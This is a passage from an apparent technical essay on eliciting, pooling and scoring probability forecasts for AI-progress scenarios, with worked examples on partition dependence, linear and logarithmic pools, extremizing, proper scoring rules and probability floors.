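The form of the answer matters most for very small probabilities. Alongside its 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed members of the public about the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when the survey asked for a percentage and about 1 in 15 million when it asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", a 750,000-fold difference.

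One explanation is that a percentage scale makes people think of numbers between 1 and 99, so someone who considers extinction very unlikely writes 1% or 5%. People usually see "1 in X" used for rare events like winning a lottery, so the same person writes one in a million. But the second format also came with examples of very rare events, which may explain much of the difference. An older study suggests that examples can shift estimates in this way. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked people how many Americans die each year from each of 41 causes. They told some participants the figure for car accidents, about 50,000, and others the figure for electrocution, about 1,000. The second group generally gave lower estimates. Both groups overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones, a pattern that a pull toward equal shares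 would also produce.

When the tournament results came out, a Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, wrote that the size of the gap had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because the experts already had considered views and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but another commenter pointed out that a smaller effect could still be large. If a change of format lowered the experts' answers by a factor of only 1,000, a 3% risk would become 3 in 100,000. Neither survey can show which format gave more accurate answers.

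### What splitting "explosive" does to the table

Together, the experiments suggest that an unlikely outcome gains probability if it is on the list and loses most of it if it isn't. We can use the formula to estimate how large the first effect could be for A and B. Suppose that A puts a 20% weight on equal shares, close to the average from Ding and Feldman's data. Each of the five scenarios then gets 4 percentage points whatever the evidence. A's 10% for explosive progress is those 4 points plus 0.8 × 7.5%, where 7.5% is the probability A would have given on the evidence alone.

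B's weight on equal shares can be at most 10%, because that weight alone would account for the full 2% that B gives a stall. Taking 10% as B's weight therefore gives the largest distortion consistent with B's answers. Now the designer splits "explosive" into two bands, 4 to just under 10 times the baseline pace and 10 times or more, without anyone learning anything new about AI.

| Scenario | A, evidence only | A, five scenarios | A, after the split | B, evidence only | B, five scenarios | B, after the split |
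|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | 7.5% | 10% | 9.3% | 0% | 2% | 1.7% |
| Slow | 20% | 20% | 19.3% | 6.7% | 8% | 7.7% |
| Steady | 38.8% | 35% | 34.3% | 75.6% | 70% | 69.7% |
| Fast | 26.3% | 25% | 24.3% | 14.4% | 15% | 14.7% |
| Explosive (both bands) | 7.5% | 10% | 12.7% | 3.3% | 5% | 6.3% |

These modest shifts can change a decision. The ministry's preparations are worthwhile only if explosive progress is more than 7% likely, so B would advise against them at 5% or 6.3%. If the designer split "explosive" into three bands, B's total would reach 7.3% and B would recommend them. A yes-or-no question about explosive progress gives each answer an equal share of 50%, so B would answer 0.9 × 3.3% + 5% = 8%, and A would answer 16%.

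The formula does not explain the fault tree results. Removing three branches cut the equal share for the affected categories from four-sevenths to a quarter, so even people who ignored the evidence and gave every branch the same number would have lost no more than 32 points. The participants lost 33 points in one version and 38 in the other, although they clearly did use evidence, since they gave the battery three times as much as "all other problems". Something else must have contributed, most likely Russo and Kolzow's explanation that people don't think of what they can't see. Leaving a scenario off the list may therefore distort probabilities much more than listing it twice.

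### A protocol for eliciting the numbers

No single wording of the question is neutral, so a careful interviewer asks in several ways and uses the differences between the answers. The residual category, "none of these", should come first. Before seeing the list, the forecaster writes down as many possible futures as they can. They then read the named scenarios and say how likely it is that none of them fits. This order is based on Russo and Kolzow's finding about causes that people fail to think of. The inference is sensible, but their result concerned the cause of the error, not this remedy. Asking about the residual alone also creates a yes-or-no question, which pulls the answer toward 50%. A forecaster with A's habits would give 10% to "none of these" even if they were sure the list was complete. The interviewer should therefore ask again with the full list in view, and treat a large gap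 between the two answers as a reason to look for missing scenarios.

The next step is to judge the same futures in two ways. From the top down, forecaster A first gives the probability that progress is faster than steady, then the probability that it is explosive if it is faster than steady. From the bottom up, forecaster A judges each band separately and adds the probabilities. There is good evidence that the order of questions affects how well people understand them. *The category size bias* (Perfecto, Nelson and Moore, 2018) examined an earlier experiment with a 26-sided die that has a letter on each face. People had put the chance of rolling "the vowel A" at 11.2% and "the consonant T" at 32.2%, although the true chance of each is 3.8%. In a replication with 505 people, the averages were 7% and 14.3%. They differed because a small group misread the question and gave the chance of rolling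 any vowel (about 20%) or any consonant (about 80%). When Perfecto and her co-authors asked about the whole category before the letter, the averages were 5.5% and 7.6%, and the difference was no longer statistically reliable.

Asking about the category first removes this misreading, but A's answers would still be pulled toward equal shares. By the formula, A would give 37% to faster-than-steady progress and, if progress is faster than steady, 27.8% to explosive progress, which multiply to 10.3%. The six-band list gives 12.7% and the direct question gives 16%. The interviewer can tell from this spread that A's probability is not firm. But the average of the three would still be too high, because all of them are above the 7.5% that A's evidence supports.

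For small probabilities, the interviewer can ask for ratios instead of percentages. For example, A could estimate what share of explosive futures would have progress at more than 100 times the baseline pace. If the answer is one in twenty, the probability is 0.5% with A's original table. A can also compare the result with familiar events of known frequency, which should range from common to very rare so that they don't all pull the answer in one direction. The survey on extinction shows that the format can change answers enormously, but not that ratios are more accurate, so the interviewer should ask for the same quantity both ways. If the two answers are as far apart as 5% and 1 in 15 million, A doesn't yet have a probability to report.

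The simplest step is to check the sum. If A answered five separate yes-or-no questions, the formula predicts 16%, 26%, 41%, 31% and 16%, for a total of 130%. The usual correction, dividing every answer by 1.3, brings the total to 100% but leaves most of the distortion in place. A's probability for explosive progress becomes 12.3%, still well above 7.5%, and steady progress becomes 31.5%, well below 38.8%. Scaling the totals of Tetlock's foxes back to 100% would have left the same problem.

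The remaining tool was designed to cancel the distortion. Clemen and Ulu explore interior additivity, a property that follows from their model. Every yes-or-no answer contains the same fixed contribution from equal shares (10 points for A), however large or small the event, so subtracting one answer from another removes it. To find A's probability of explosive progress, the interviewer asks how likely progress is to be fast or explosive (37%), then how likely it is to be fast (31%). The difference is 6 points. The other bands work the same way.

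| Scenario | First answer | Second answer | Difference | Rescaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | stall or slow: 32% | slow: 26% | 6 | 7.5% |
| Slow | stall or slow: 32% | stall: 16% | 16 | 20% |
| Steady | steady or fast: 62% | fast: 31% | 31 | 38.8% |
| Fast | fast or explosive: 37% | explosive: 16% | 21 | 26.3% |
| Explosive | fast or explosive: 37% | fast: 31% | 6 | 7.5% |

The differences add up to 80 because A puts an 80% weight on the evidence, and dividing them by 0.8 gives what A would have said without the pull. The interviewer doesn't need to know the weight in advance. The method needs seven questions, while the original table needed four numbers. It suits quantities on a scale, such as the pace of progress, better than unrelated stories.

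Clemen and Ulu describe their evidence that the method reduces partition dependence as preliminary. The method also depends on the weight being the same for every question, but the implied weights from Ding and Feldman's five questions ranged from 4% to 47%. Rounding can also change the result. If A rounds each answer to the nearest 5%, the difference for explosive progress is 5 points (35 minus 30), the five differences add up to 75, and the rescaled probability is 6.7%. That is below the ministry's 7% threshold, so the rounding would lead it to decide against the preparations.

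## Combining several people's distributions

Forecaster A gives explosive progress a probability of 10%, and forecaster B gives it 5%. The ministry's preparations are worth buying if the probability is above 7%. A minister who wants to use both opinions has to combine the two distributions into one, which is called pooling. Most research on pooling concerns two formulas, which can give very different probabilities for unlikely scenarios.

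### Two ways to average

The linear pool is a weighted arithmetic average. If A has weight w and B has weight 1 − w, the pooled probability of scenario j is

linear(j) = w × A(j) + (1 − w) × B(j).

The logarithmic pool is a weighted geometric average, rescaled so that the total is 100%:

logarithmic(j) = A(j)^w × B(j)^(1 − w) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all the scenarios. With equal weights, each numerator is the square root of A's probability times B's.

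| Scenario | A | B | Linear pool | Geometric average before rescaling | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | 10% | 2% | 6% | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| Slow | 20% | 8% | 14% | 12.6% | 13.6% |
| Steady | 35% | 70% | 52.5% | 49.5% | 53.2% |
| Fast | 25% | 15% | 20% | 19.4% | 20.8% |
| Explosive | 10% | 5% | 7.5% | 7.1% | 7.6% |

Both pools give a probability above 7% for explosive progress, so the ministry would go ahead with either one. The weights matter more than the formula here. The linear pool's probability falls below 7% if A's weight is under 40%.

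The linear and logarithmic pools differ most when one person's probability is many times another's. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the example of two people who assign an event probabilities of 10% and 0.1%. The linear pool is 5.05%, while the logarithmic pool is about 1%. If the sceptic had said 1% instead of 0.1%, the linear pool would rise only to 5.5%, but the logarithmic pool would roughly triple, to 3.2%.

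If B gave a stall 0%, the logarithmic pool would also give it 0%, even if A gave it 90%, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. Adamczewski ran into this problem when reanalysing a 2023 survey of AI researchers. For nearly every future year, many of the fitted answers were indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, which made a geometric average unusable. One remedy is to replace every zero with a small number, but the result then depends heavily on the number chosen. If A gives 10% on a yes-or-no question and B's zero is replaced with 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%, the logarithmic pool is 3.2%, 1.0% or 0.3% respectively.

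Whether the linear or logarithmic pool is better depends on why people differ. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know which to trust. If exactly one of them is right, and each is equally likely to be, the linear pool gives the right answer, which is the average of the two, 5.5%. The logarithmic pool suits cases where both experts have something to contribute. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, interpret it as an average of the experts' evidence.

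### Merging scenarios before or after pooling

With the linear pool, it makes no difference whether someone merges two scenarios before pooling or afterwards. For any scenarios X and Y,

linear(X or Y) = w × [A(X) + A(Y)] + (1 − w) × [B(X) + B(Y)] = linear(X) + linear(Y).

The logarithmic pool can give a scenario a different total probability when the scenario is split, because the square root of a sum is not the sum of the square roots. For example, the pooled probability of "explosive" would change if the designer split it at 10 times the baseline pace, and A and B kept their totals of 10% and 5% but disagreed about which half was more likely.

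| Scenario | A | B | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to just under 10 times | 9% | 0.5% | 4.75% | 2.35% |
| 10 times or more | 1% | 4.5% | 2.75% | 2.35% |
| Explosive in total | 10% | 5% | 7.5% | 4.7% |

The split lowers the logarithmic pool's probability of explosive progress from 7.6% to 4.7%, so the ministry would cancel its preparations although neither forecaster has become less worried. This effect is separate from the psychological pull toward equal shares, because the forecasters' own totals stay the same. A designer who wanted a low figure could get one by splitting a scenario wherever the experts disagree.

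*Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) reviews a theorem that, with more than two possible outcomes, only linear pools both resist such manipulation and return the experts' own distribution when they all agree. But a linear pool has to keep each expert's weight the same across all scenarios. If A has a weight of 80% on explosive progress and 50% on everything else, the pooled probabilities add up to 101.5%. A panel therefore can't simply give its robotics expert more weight on robots and its economist more weight on jobs.

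### Evidence before or after pooling

The logarithmic pool has a different advantage. When new evidence arrives, each forecaster multiplies the probability of scenario j by L(j), the chance of seeing that evidence in that scenario, and then rescales. If everyone agrees on L, pooling the updated forecasts gives numerators of

[A(j) × L(j)]^w × [B(j) × L(j)]^(1 − w) = A(j)^w × B(j)^(1 − w) × L(j),

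because the two powers of L add up to 1. The right-hand side is also what someone gets by pooling first and updating afterwards, so the order makes no difference.

With the linear pool, the order of updating and averaging can make a large difference. Suppose two people give an event probabilities of 10% and 0.1%, then see evidence that is 100 times as likely if the event is coming as if it is not. Their probabilities rise to 91.7% and 9.1%, which average 50.4%. A reader who had only their original average of 5.05%, and updated it on the same evidence, would reach 84.2%. The logarithmic pool gives 51.3% in either order.

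The gap between 50.4% and 84.2% comes from the weights. The first person considered the evidence much more likely than the second did, so if only one of them can be right, the evidence is a reason to trust the first more. Someone who adjusts the weights to reflect this gets 84.2% whether they average or update first. Published surveys rarely adjust the weights this way. A reader who updates last spring's average for this autumn's news should therefore expect a fresh survey to give a different answer, even if every respondent reasons correctly. Dietrich and List add that a person who controls when a group learns something could use the timing to steer the result of a linear pool.

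### Pools and scores

An expert's log score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. In *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied a family of averages that runs from the smallest of the experts' probabilities to the largest and includes the geometric and arithmetic averages. They proved that the geometric average, the arithmetic average and every average between them score at least as well as the experts do on average, whichever outcome occurs. Averages outside that range can do worse. In the table of A's and B's five scenarios, the unrescaled geometric average is the probability that would earn exactly the average of their two log scores, and both pools are above it in every row.

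Neyman and Roughgarden match each pool to a scoring rule: the logarithmic pool to the log score, and the linear pool to the Brier score, which uses squared errors. A consultant who is paid by score, and who pays A and B half of their own scores each, earns the same profit in every scenario by reporting the matching pool. No other report guarantees as much. With the log score, the logarithmic pool of A and B is 7.5% higher than their geometric average in every row, while the linear pool's margin over that average ranges from 34% for a stall down to 3% for fast progress. With the Brier score, the linear pool beats the average of A's and B's scores by 0.039 in all five scenarios.

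The choice of pool depends partly on which errors a person considers important. Someone who regards 1% and 0.1% as very different forecasts of a catastrophe has a reason to use the log score and the logarithmic pool, while seeing them as almost the same is a reason to use the linear pool.

### Medians that don't add up

Surveys often report medians, which a few extreme answers can't distort. But the medians for a set of scenarios may not add up to 100%. Suppose three people divide 100% among three scenarios as (70, 20, 10), (20, 70, 10) and (10, 20, 70). The medians are 20, 20 and 10, which add up to 50%. Rescaling them gives 40, 40 and 20, whereas the linear pool gives 33.3, 36.7 and 30. Taking medians discards most of the third person's confidence in the third scenario. For this reason, Murphy and colleagues report averages on LEAP's two questions about overall AI scenarios, and medians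 elsewhere.

If the scenarios lie on a scale, taking the medians of the cumulative probabilities gives a distribution that adds up to 100%. For example, if three people give the first scenario 70%, 20% and 10%, and the first two scenarios together 90%, 90% and 30%, the medians are 20% and 90%. The combined distribution is therefore 20%, 70% and 10%. This works for arrival years or the pace of progress, but not for scenarios with no natural order, because the result depends on how they are ordered. Here, moving the third scenario to the front would raise the first scenario's probability from 20% to 70%.

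### Extremizing

Forecasters may each have different evidence for the same conclusion. If three people start from 50%, and each has independent evidence that moves them to 70%, their combined evidence justifies about 93%, but both pools would still give 70%. Dietrich and List argue that averaging is wrong in such cases and recommend multiplying the probabilities instead.

A milder remedy is extremizing, which moves the pooled forecast closer to 0% or 100%. One way is to raise the odds to a power above 1. With a power of 1.5, a pooled 70% becomes 78%. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows, in a model of forecasters with different information, that slight extremizing is more likely to improve the pooled forecast than to harm it. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* gives a simpler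 reason to extremize. Random errors near the ends of the scale have more room to go toward the middle, so they pull an average, but not a median, toward 50%.

With many scenarios, extremizing can greatly reduce the probabilities of the unlikely ones. Raising each probability in A and B's linear pool to the power 1.5 and rescaling increases steady progress from 52.5% to 68.2% and reduces explosive progress from 7.5% to 3.7%. Applying the same method to the yes-or-no question of whether progress will be explosive reduces the 7.5% to 2.3%.

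It is also unclear which direction to extremize in. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016) describes extremizing more precisely as a move away from a prior probability, meaning the forecast people would make without their particular evidence. A prior of 50% may be fair for a two-way question with no history, but not for explosive AI progress. If the prior is 2%, then A and B's evidence has raised the probability to 7.5%, and applying the same power of 1.5 to the change in the odds raises it further, to 13.9%. With a prior of 50%, the same forecasts and adjustment give 2.3%, and nobody has agreed on which prior to use. The case for extremizing is also weaker when forecasters share most of their information, and people who forecast AI mostly read the same benchmark results and company announcements.

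### Experts who use different lists

Forecasters often divide the future into different sets of scenarios. Bordley (2009), in *Combining the Opinions of Experts Who Partition Events Differently*, warns that making them all use one set could make their answers less informative, and presents a method for updating on the probabilities that experts assign to different sets.

When one scenario list is a coarser version of another, the forecasts can be pooled over the coarse categories and then split using the finer forecasts. Suppose forecaster C uses three scenarios and gives 40% to anything faster than steady progress. A gives this category 35% and B gives it 20%, so the linear pool of all three is 31.7%. In the pool of A and B alone, explosive progress makes up 7.5 of the 27.5 percentage points for faster-than-steady progress. Applying that share to 31.7% gives explosive progress 8.6%. This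 assumes that C would have split the category as A and B did.

The calculation fails if C's "fast" begins at twice the baseline pace and A's at 1.5 times, because the two lists share no boundary there. Someone then has to fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and pool the curves. Murphy and colleagues do this for LEAP's numerical questions by asking for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, fitting a curve to each expert's three numbers and averaging the curves. They caution that the results are less reliable in the tails, where the curves extend beyond the experts' answers, and AI's most drastic outcomes are usually in the tails.

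### Answers that break the rules, and weights

*Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2008) deals with experts who give probabilities that don't add up, or who skip questions. One natural way to correct inconsistent probabilities is to find the consistent set closest to what the expert said, measured by squared distance. For a list of scenarios, this usually means adding the same amount to every probability, or subtracting it. A's five yes-or-no answers (16%, 26%, 41%, 31% and 16%) add up to 130%, so the correction takes 6 points off each. This gives 10%, 20%, 35%, 25% and 10%, exactly what A gave when answering the whole list at once. That is better than dividing by 1.3, though the result keeps the pull toward equal shares in A's original table.

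Coherence weighting gives more weight to experts whose probabilities need less adjustment to be consistent. It is useful for AI scenarios because it doesn't require any questions to have resolved. However, consistency is a weak test of knowledge. A's and B's columns both add up to 100%, so coherence weighting would give them equal weight.

Weighting by track record is a more direct test, but it requires resolved questions. Neyman and Roughgarden show that, with a bounded scoring rule and its matching pool, the weights can be learned by shifting them slightly after each question resolves, in the direction that would have improved the score. The guaranteed limit on the average shortfall against the best fixed weights shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions.

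Weights based on a short record can mislead. Suppose A and B start with equal weights, the ministry reweights them by the probability each gave to the first result, and each repeats their forecast for the next period. If progress turns out steady, B's weight rises to two-thirds and the linear pool for explosive progress is 6.7%. If progress stalls, A's weight rises to five-sixths and the pool is 9.2%. The first result alone would therefore decide whether the ministry buys its preparations.

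Some methods do better than equal weights. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared many methods on three datasets and found that most of them beat the simple average and the median. But nobody can yet run such a comparison on AI scenario forecasts for 2031.

### Two camps behind one average

If everyone on one panel gives an event 50%, while half of another panel says 1% and half says 99%, both pooling methods give 50% for each panel. But the second panel's members disagree, and a well-chosen question that resolves soon might show which camp is right.

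Adamczewski found a split of this kind in the 2023 survey. Researchers' probabilities that machines could do every occupation by 2080 or 2100 formed one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%, so an average in the middle describes hardly anyone's view. He recommends publishing the range of individual answers with the combined curve. In his combined estimate for automating all tasks or occupations, the median probability for 2048 is 20%, but the middle half of experts' answers range from 1% to 60%.

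Murphy and colleagues measured how much of the spread in LEAP's pooled forecasts comes from disagreement. They split the variance the way Karger and colleagues did for economic growth, but with people in place of scenarios. Across all questions that let experts express uncertainty, 49% of the variance was uncertainty within each expert's forecast, and 51% was disagreement between experts. Among members of the public, only 37% was uncertainty within each person's forecast.

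For one question, experts forecast the share of American work hours that generative AI would assist. The standard deviation of the pooled forecast grew from 5.7 percentage points for 2025 to 22 for 2030. The part due to each expert's own uncertainty fell from 65% to 53%, so disagreement among the experts accounted for more of the spread for 2030.

A linear pool counts all this disagreement as uncertainty, which can make the pooled forecast too wide. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that averaging well-calibrated forecasts in this way produces a miscalibrated one. *Forecast Uncertainty, Disagreement, and the Linear Pool* (Knüppel and Krüger, 2019) examines economic forecasts and proposes a combination that leaves out disagreement when it has no predictive value. In some of the paper's applications, this combination forecast clearly better than the linear pool. Nobody knows yet whether experts'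 disagreement about AI in 2030 or 2040 has predictive value. Until that is known, showing the 49% and 51% alongside the pooled curve is more useful to readers than showing the curve alone.

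## Scoring a distribution when one scenario comes true

Suppose 2031 has ended and METR's estimates put the average pace of progress at twice the 2023–2025 level, which counts as "fast". Forecaster A gave that scenario 25% and forecaster B gave it 15%, so A did better. How much better depends on the scoring rule, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number.

### Making honesty the best policy

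The obvious rule, which gives each forecaster the probability they put on the outcome, rewards exaggerated confidence. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* calls this the naive score. Under it, A gets 0.25 and B gets 0.15. A expects an honest report to score 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.35² + 0.25² + 0.1², or 0.245, but would expect to score 0.35 by claiming to be 100% sure of steady progress.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can never expect to score better by reporting something other than what they believe. It is strictly proper if they always expect to score worse by doing so. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, the meteorologist Glenn Brier was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster couldn't exploit, in 1950. The computer scientist John McCarthy stated the general condition in 1956.

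The log score is strictly proper, and the proof is short. Suppose a forecaster believes the probabilities q1, q2 and so on but reports p1, p2 and so on. The expected log score of the report is the sum of q × ln p over all scenarios. An honest report would have earned the sum of q × ln q, so the expected loss from misreporting is

loss = −(q1 ln(p1/q1) + q2 ln(p2/q2) + …).

For any positive number x, ln x is at most x − 1, and the two are equal only when x is 1. Substituting p/q for x shows that each term q ln(p/q) is at most p − q. The p's and the q's each sum to 1, so the terms sum to at most zero and the loss is at least zero. It is zero only if every p equals its q. Scenarios the forecaster considers impossible drop out of the sum, and giving them any probability increases the loss. Statisticians call this loss the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

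### Four rules for a list of scenarios

Write p_k for the probability a forecaster gave to the scenario that occurred. Three common rules are

log score = ln p_k

Brier score = 1 − 2p_k + (p1² + p2² + …)

spherical score = p_k / √(p1² + p2² + …).

The Brier formula is the expanded form of the sum of squared differences between forecast and outcome. The ranked probability score applies only to ordered scenarios. For each boundary between neighbouring scenarios, it takes the total forecast probability below the boundary, subtracts 1 if the outcome fell below it, and squares the result. The score is the sum of these squares. Higher is better for the log and spherical scores, and lower is better for the Brier and ranked probability scores.

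| What happens | Log: A | Log: B | Brier: A | Brier: B | Spherical: A | Spherical: B | Ranked: A | Ranked: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stall | −2.30 | −3.91 | 1.045 | 1.482 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 1.43 | 1.81 |
| Slow | −1.61 | −2.53 | 0.845 | 1.362 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Steady | −1.05 | −0.36 | 0.545 | 0.122 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Fast | −1.39 | −1.90 | 0.745 | 1.222 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
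| Explosive | −2.30 | −3.00 | 1.045 | 1.422 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 1.33 | 1.55 |

All four rules are strictly proper. Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, shows that the expected Brier score splits into a part the forecaster can't change and the sum of squared differences between the reported and believed probabilities, which is smallest when the report is honest. The expected spherical score depends on the angle between the reported and believed probabilities, treated as vectors, and is highest when they point the same way. The ranked score adds up a Brier-type score for each yes-or-no question of the form "will progress be below this boundary?", so an honest report gives the best expected score on each part.

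Published Brier scores are directly comparable only if they use the same version of the formula. Many platforms score a yes-or-no question as (p − outcome)², which is half the sum of squared errors over both answers, and Machete divides the sum by the number of categories.

### When proper rules give different rankings

All four rules put the same forecaster ahead in every row of the table, but they don't always agree. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so whoever chooses the rule has to decide which mistakes matter.

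Scoring rules differ in whether they count the probabilities given to scenarios that didn't happen. Suppose progress turns out fast, and compare a forecaster who had put 25% on fast and 75% on steady with one who had given all five scenarios 20%. The log score is local, meaning that it uses only the probability of the outcome that occurred, so the first forecaster does better (−1.39 against −1.61). The Brier score, where lower is better, also penalizes the 75% on steady, so the second forecaster does better (0.80 against 1.125). The spherical score also favors the second forecaster. With three or more outcomes, the log score is the only strictly proper local rule, apart from changes of scale.

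Locality makes a log score easy to interpret as evidence. The forecaster who said 25% gave the actual outcome a higher probability than the one who said 20%, so anyone choosing between the two forecasts as descriptions of the world should move slightly toward the first. The Brier score favors the second. A ministry that had trusted the first forecaster would have planned almost entirely for steady progress, and it may reasonably want a score that reflects this.

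The ranked score also differs from the others in giving credit for near misses. A's Brier score is 1.045 whether progress stalls or explodes, because A gave both scenarios 10%. The ranked scores are 1.43 for a stall and 1.33 for an explosion, because A put 35% on progress faster than steady and only 30% on progress slower than steady, which leaves A slightly closer to an explosion. The effect can be much larger. Suppose another forecaster gave stall 35% and steady 10% but otherwise agreed with A. If progress is fast, this forecaster gets the same log, Brier and spherical scores as A, but a worse ranked score, 0.86 instead of 0.53. Raja, Pinson and colleagues (2022), in *A Market for Trading Forecasts*, call a rule with this property sensitive to distance. Most people would want this property when scoring forecasts of the pace of progress or the year a capability arrives, but it makes no sense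 for an unordered list such as the goals an AI might have.

Splitting a category also affects the rules differently. Suppose the designer divides "explosive" at ten times the baseline pace. A gave explosive progress 10% and thinks that, if it happens, there is a 40% chance it will be above that line. If it is, A's log score is ln 0.04 = ln 0.10 + ln 0.40 = −2.30 − 0.92 = −3.22. Log scores always add along the branches of a tree, so A gets the same total from one six-way question as from a five-way question followed by a two-way one. A's Brier scores for the two separate questions would be 1.045 and 0.72, which add up to 1.765, but the Brier score for the six-way question is 1.160.

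Splitting a scenario can therefore change the gap between two forecasters' scores. If the designer halves the steady band, and A and B each divide their probability for it evenly, B's lead when either half occurs stays at 0.69 on the log score but shrinks from 0.42 to 0.26 on the Brier score. The ranked score gains a term for each new boundary, so drawing many boundaries at the fast end gives that end more influence. The continuous ranked probability score, which meteorologists use widely, avoids this dependence on boundaries by adding up the squared gaps over the whole scale. But someone still has to choose the scale, and measuring pace in multiples gives the explosive end more influence than measuring it in logarithms would.

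Machete finds that the rules also differ in how they treat errors of equal size in opposite directions. Suppose explosive progress really has a 10% chance, and one forecaster says 5% while another says 15%. Their expected Brier scores are identical, but the forecaster who said 15% has the better expected log score, and the one who said 5% has the better expected spherical score. In general, for a yes-or-no question, the log score favours erring toward more uncertainty and the spherical score toward less. A ministry worried about complacency therefore has a reason to avoid the spherical score.

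It might also want to give extra weight to the outcomes it fears. If it calculated log scores only when progress turned out fast or explosive, forecasters would lose nothing by putting all their probability on those two outcomes. *Weighted scoringRules* (Allen, 2023) describes weighted scores that remain proper. The conditional likelihood score judges only how a forecaster divided the probability among the outcomes of interest. If progress is fast, B does better on this score because B gave fast 15 of the 20 percentage points it put on fast or explosive progress, or 75%, against A's 71%. But the score ignores the much higher total probability A gave to those two outcomes. The censored likelihood score corrects this by merging stall, slow and steady into one category and applying the log score to that category, fast and explosive.

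### Rare outcomes

Earthquake researchers have been scoring forecasts of unlikely events for longer than AI forecasters have. *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) sets the true probability of an earthquake at 0.1%, about what a model gave for a magnitude above 5.5 around the Italian city of L'Aquila just before the destructive earthquake there in 2009. The expected Brier penalty for a wrong forecast is proportional to the square of the error. A forecast of zero, which calls the earthquake impossible, is off by 0.1 percentage points, and a forecast of 0.3% is off by 0.2 points, so the second has four times the penalty. A forecast of zero therefore has a better expected Brier score than any forecast above 0.2%.

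On the log score, the forecast of 0.3% scores about 0.0009 worse per question on average than the correct 0.1%. The forecast of zero scores infinitely worse on average, because the earthquake might happen and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Serafini and colleagues recommend choosing the scoring rule according to how the forecast will be used. If officials will sound an alarm when the probability passes a threshold, overconfidence can lead to deaths, and the log score may be the right choice. Where overconfidence is less dangerous, the Brier score may be suitable.

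The same thing happens in the five-scenario table. If B had given a stall 0% and slow progress 10%, and a stall had then happened, B's Brier score would have been only slightly worse, at 1.525 instead of 1.482, but B's log score would have been infinitely bad.

When a set of questions mixes rare events with even ones, the Brier score also barely reflects skill on the rare ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of fifty questions with a 50% chance of "yes" and fifty with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly, but does no better than always answering 50% on the others, averages about 0.125 on the single-term Brier score. A forecaster who knows only how often the rare events happen, but is moderately good at the even questions, averages about 0.1, a better score. For a survey on AI catastrophes,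 this ranking would be backwards. Metaculus uses log scores partly because it wants to forecast unlikely but consequential events.

### Floors

The log score's severity is also its main practical problem, since one surprise can outweigh a good record. Platforms therefore limit how extreme a forecast can be. Metaculus requires yes-or-no forecasts to lie between 0.1% and 99.9%, according to its current *Scores FAQ*. This keeps its Baseline score, explained below, between −897 and +99.9.

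With a floor, a forecaster who thinks an outcome has a 1 in 100,000 chance can't say so, and gets the same score as someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 1,000. A floor of 1% would be harmless for the five bands, but on a list of 35 combinations it would fix 35 percentage points of probability regardless of what forecasters believed. For questions about whole numbers, Metaculus avoids this problem by dividing a 1% minimum by the number of possible outcomes, which would give each of 35 outcomes a minimum of about 0.03%.

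A better argument for floors is that outcomes are sometimes recorded wrongly. Paleka and colleagues analyse a case in which true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100% and each recorded answer has the same chance of being wrong. If 2% of answers are wrong, a forecaster who knows every true probability gets a better average log score by keeping forecasts between 3.8% and 96.2%. The gain is tiny, at less than 0.001 per question, but it would be larger in a set with many near-certain questions, where a wrong answer lowers the score more.

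The log score still rewards honesty here, but about the chance that the judge will record the event, which can differ from the chance that it happens. A forecaster who believes an event has a 0.1% chance, and that 2% of records are wrong, should report about 2.1%. That figure reflects the judge's error rate more than the chance of the event, and the problem can be worse when a panel's opinion settles the question.

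### Baselines and rivals

A log score of −1.39 means little by itself, so Metaculus converts it into two others. The Baseline score compares a forecast with an equal share for every option. With N options it is

Baseline = 100 × (ln p_k − ln(1/N)) / ln N.

Giving every scenario the same probability earns a baseline score of 0, and certainty in the right one earns 100. If progress is fast, A gets +14 and B gets −18. If it is steady, A gets +35 and B gets +78. The formula multiplies a log score by one constant and adds another, both fixed in advance, so it stays proper. But the constants depend on the number of scenarios, so baseline scores from lists of different lengths aren't directly comparable. If the designer splits "explosive" in two and progress is steady, A's score rises from +35 to +41 because guessing among six options is harder than guessing among five.

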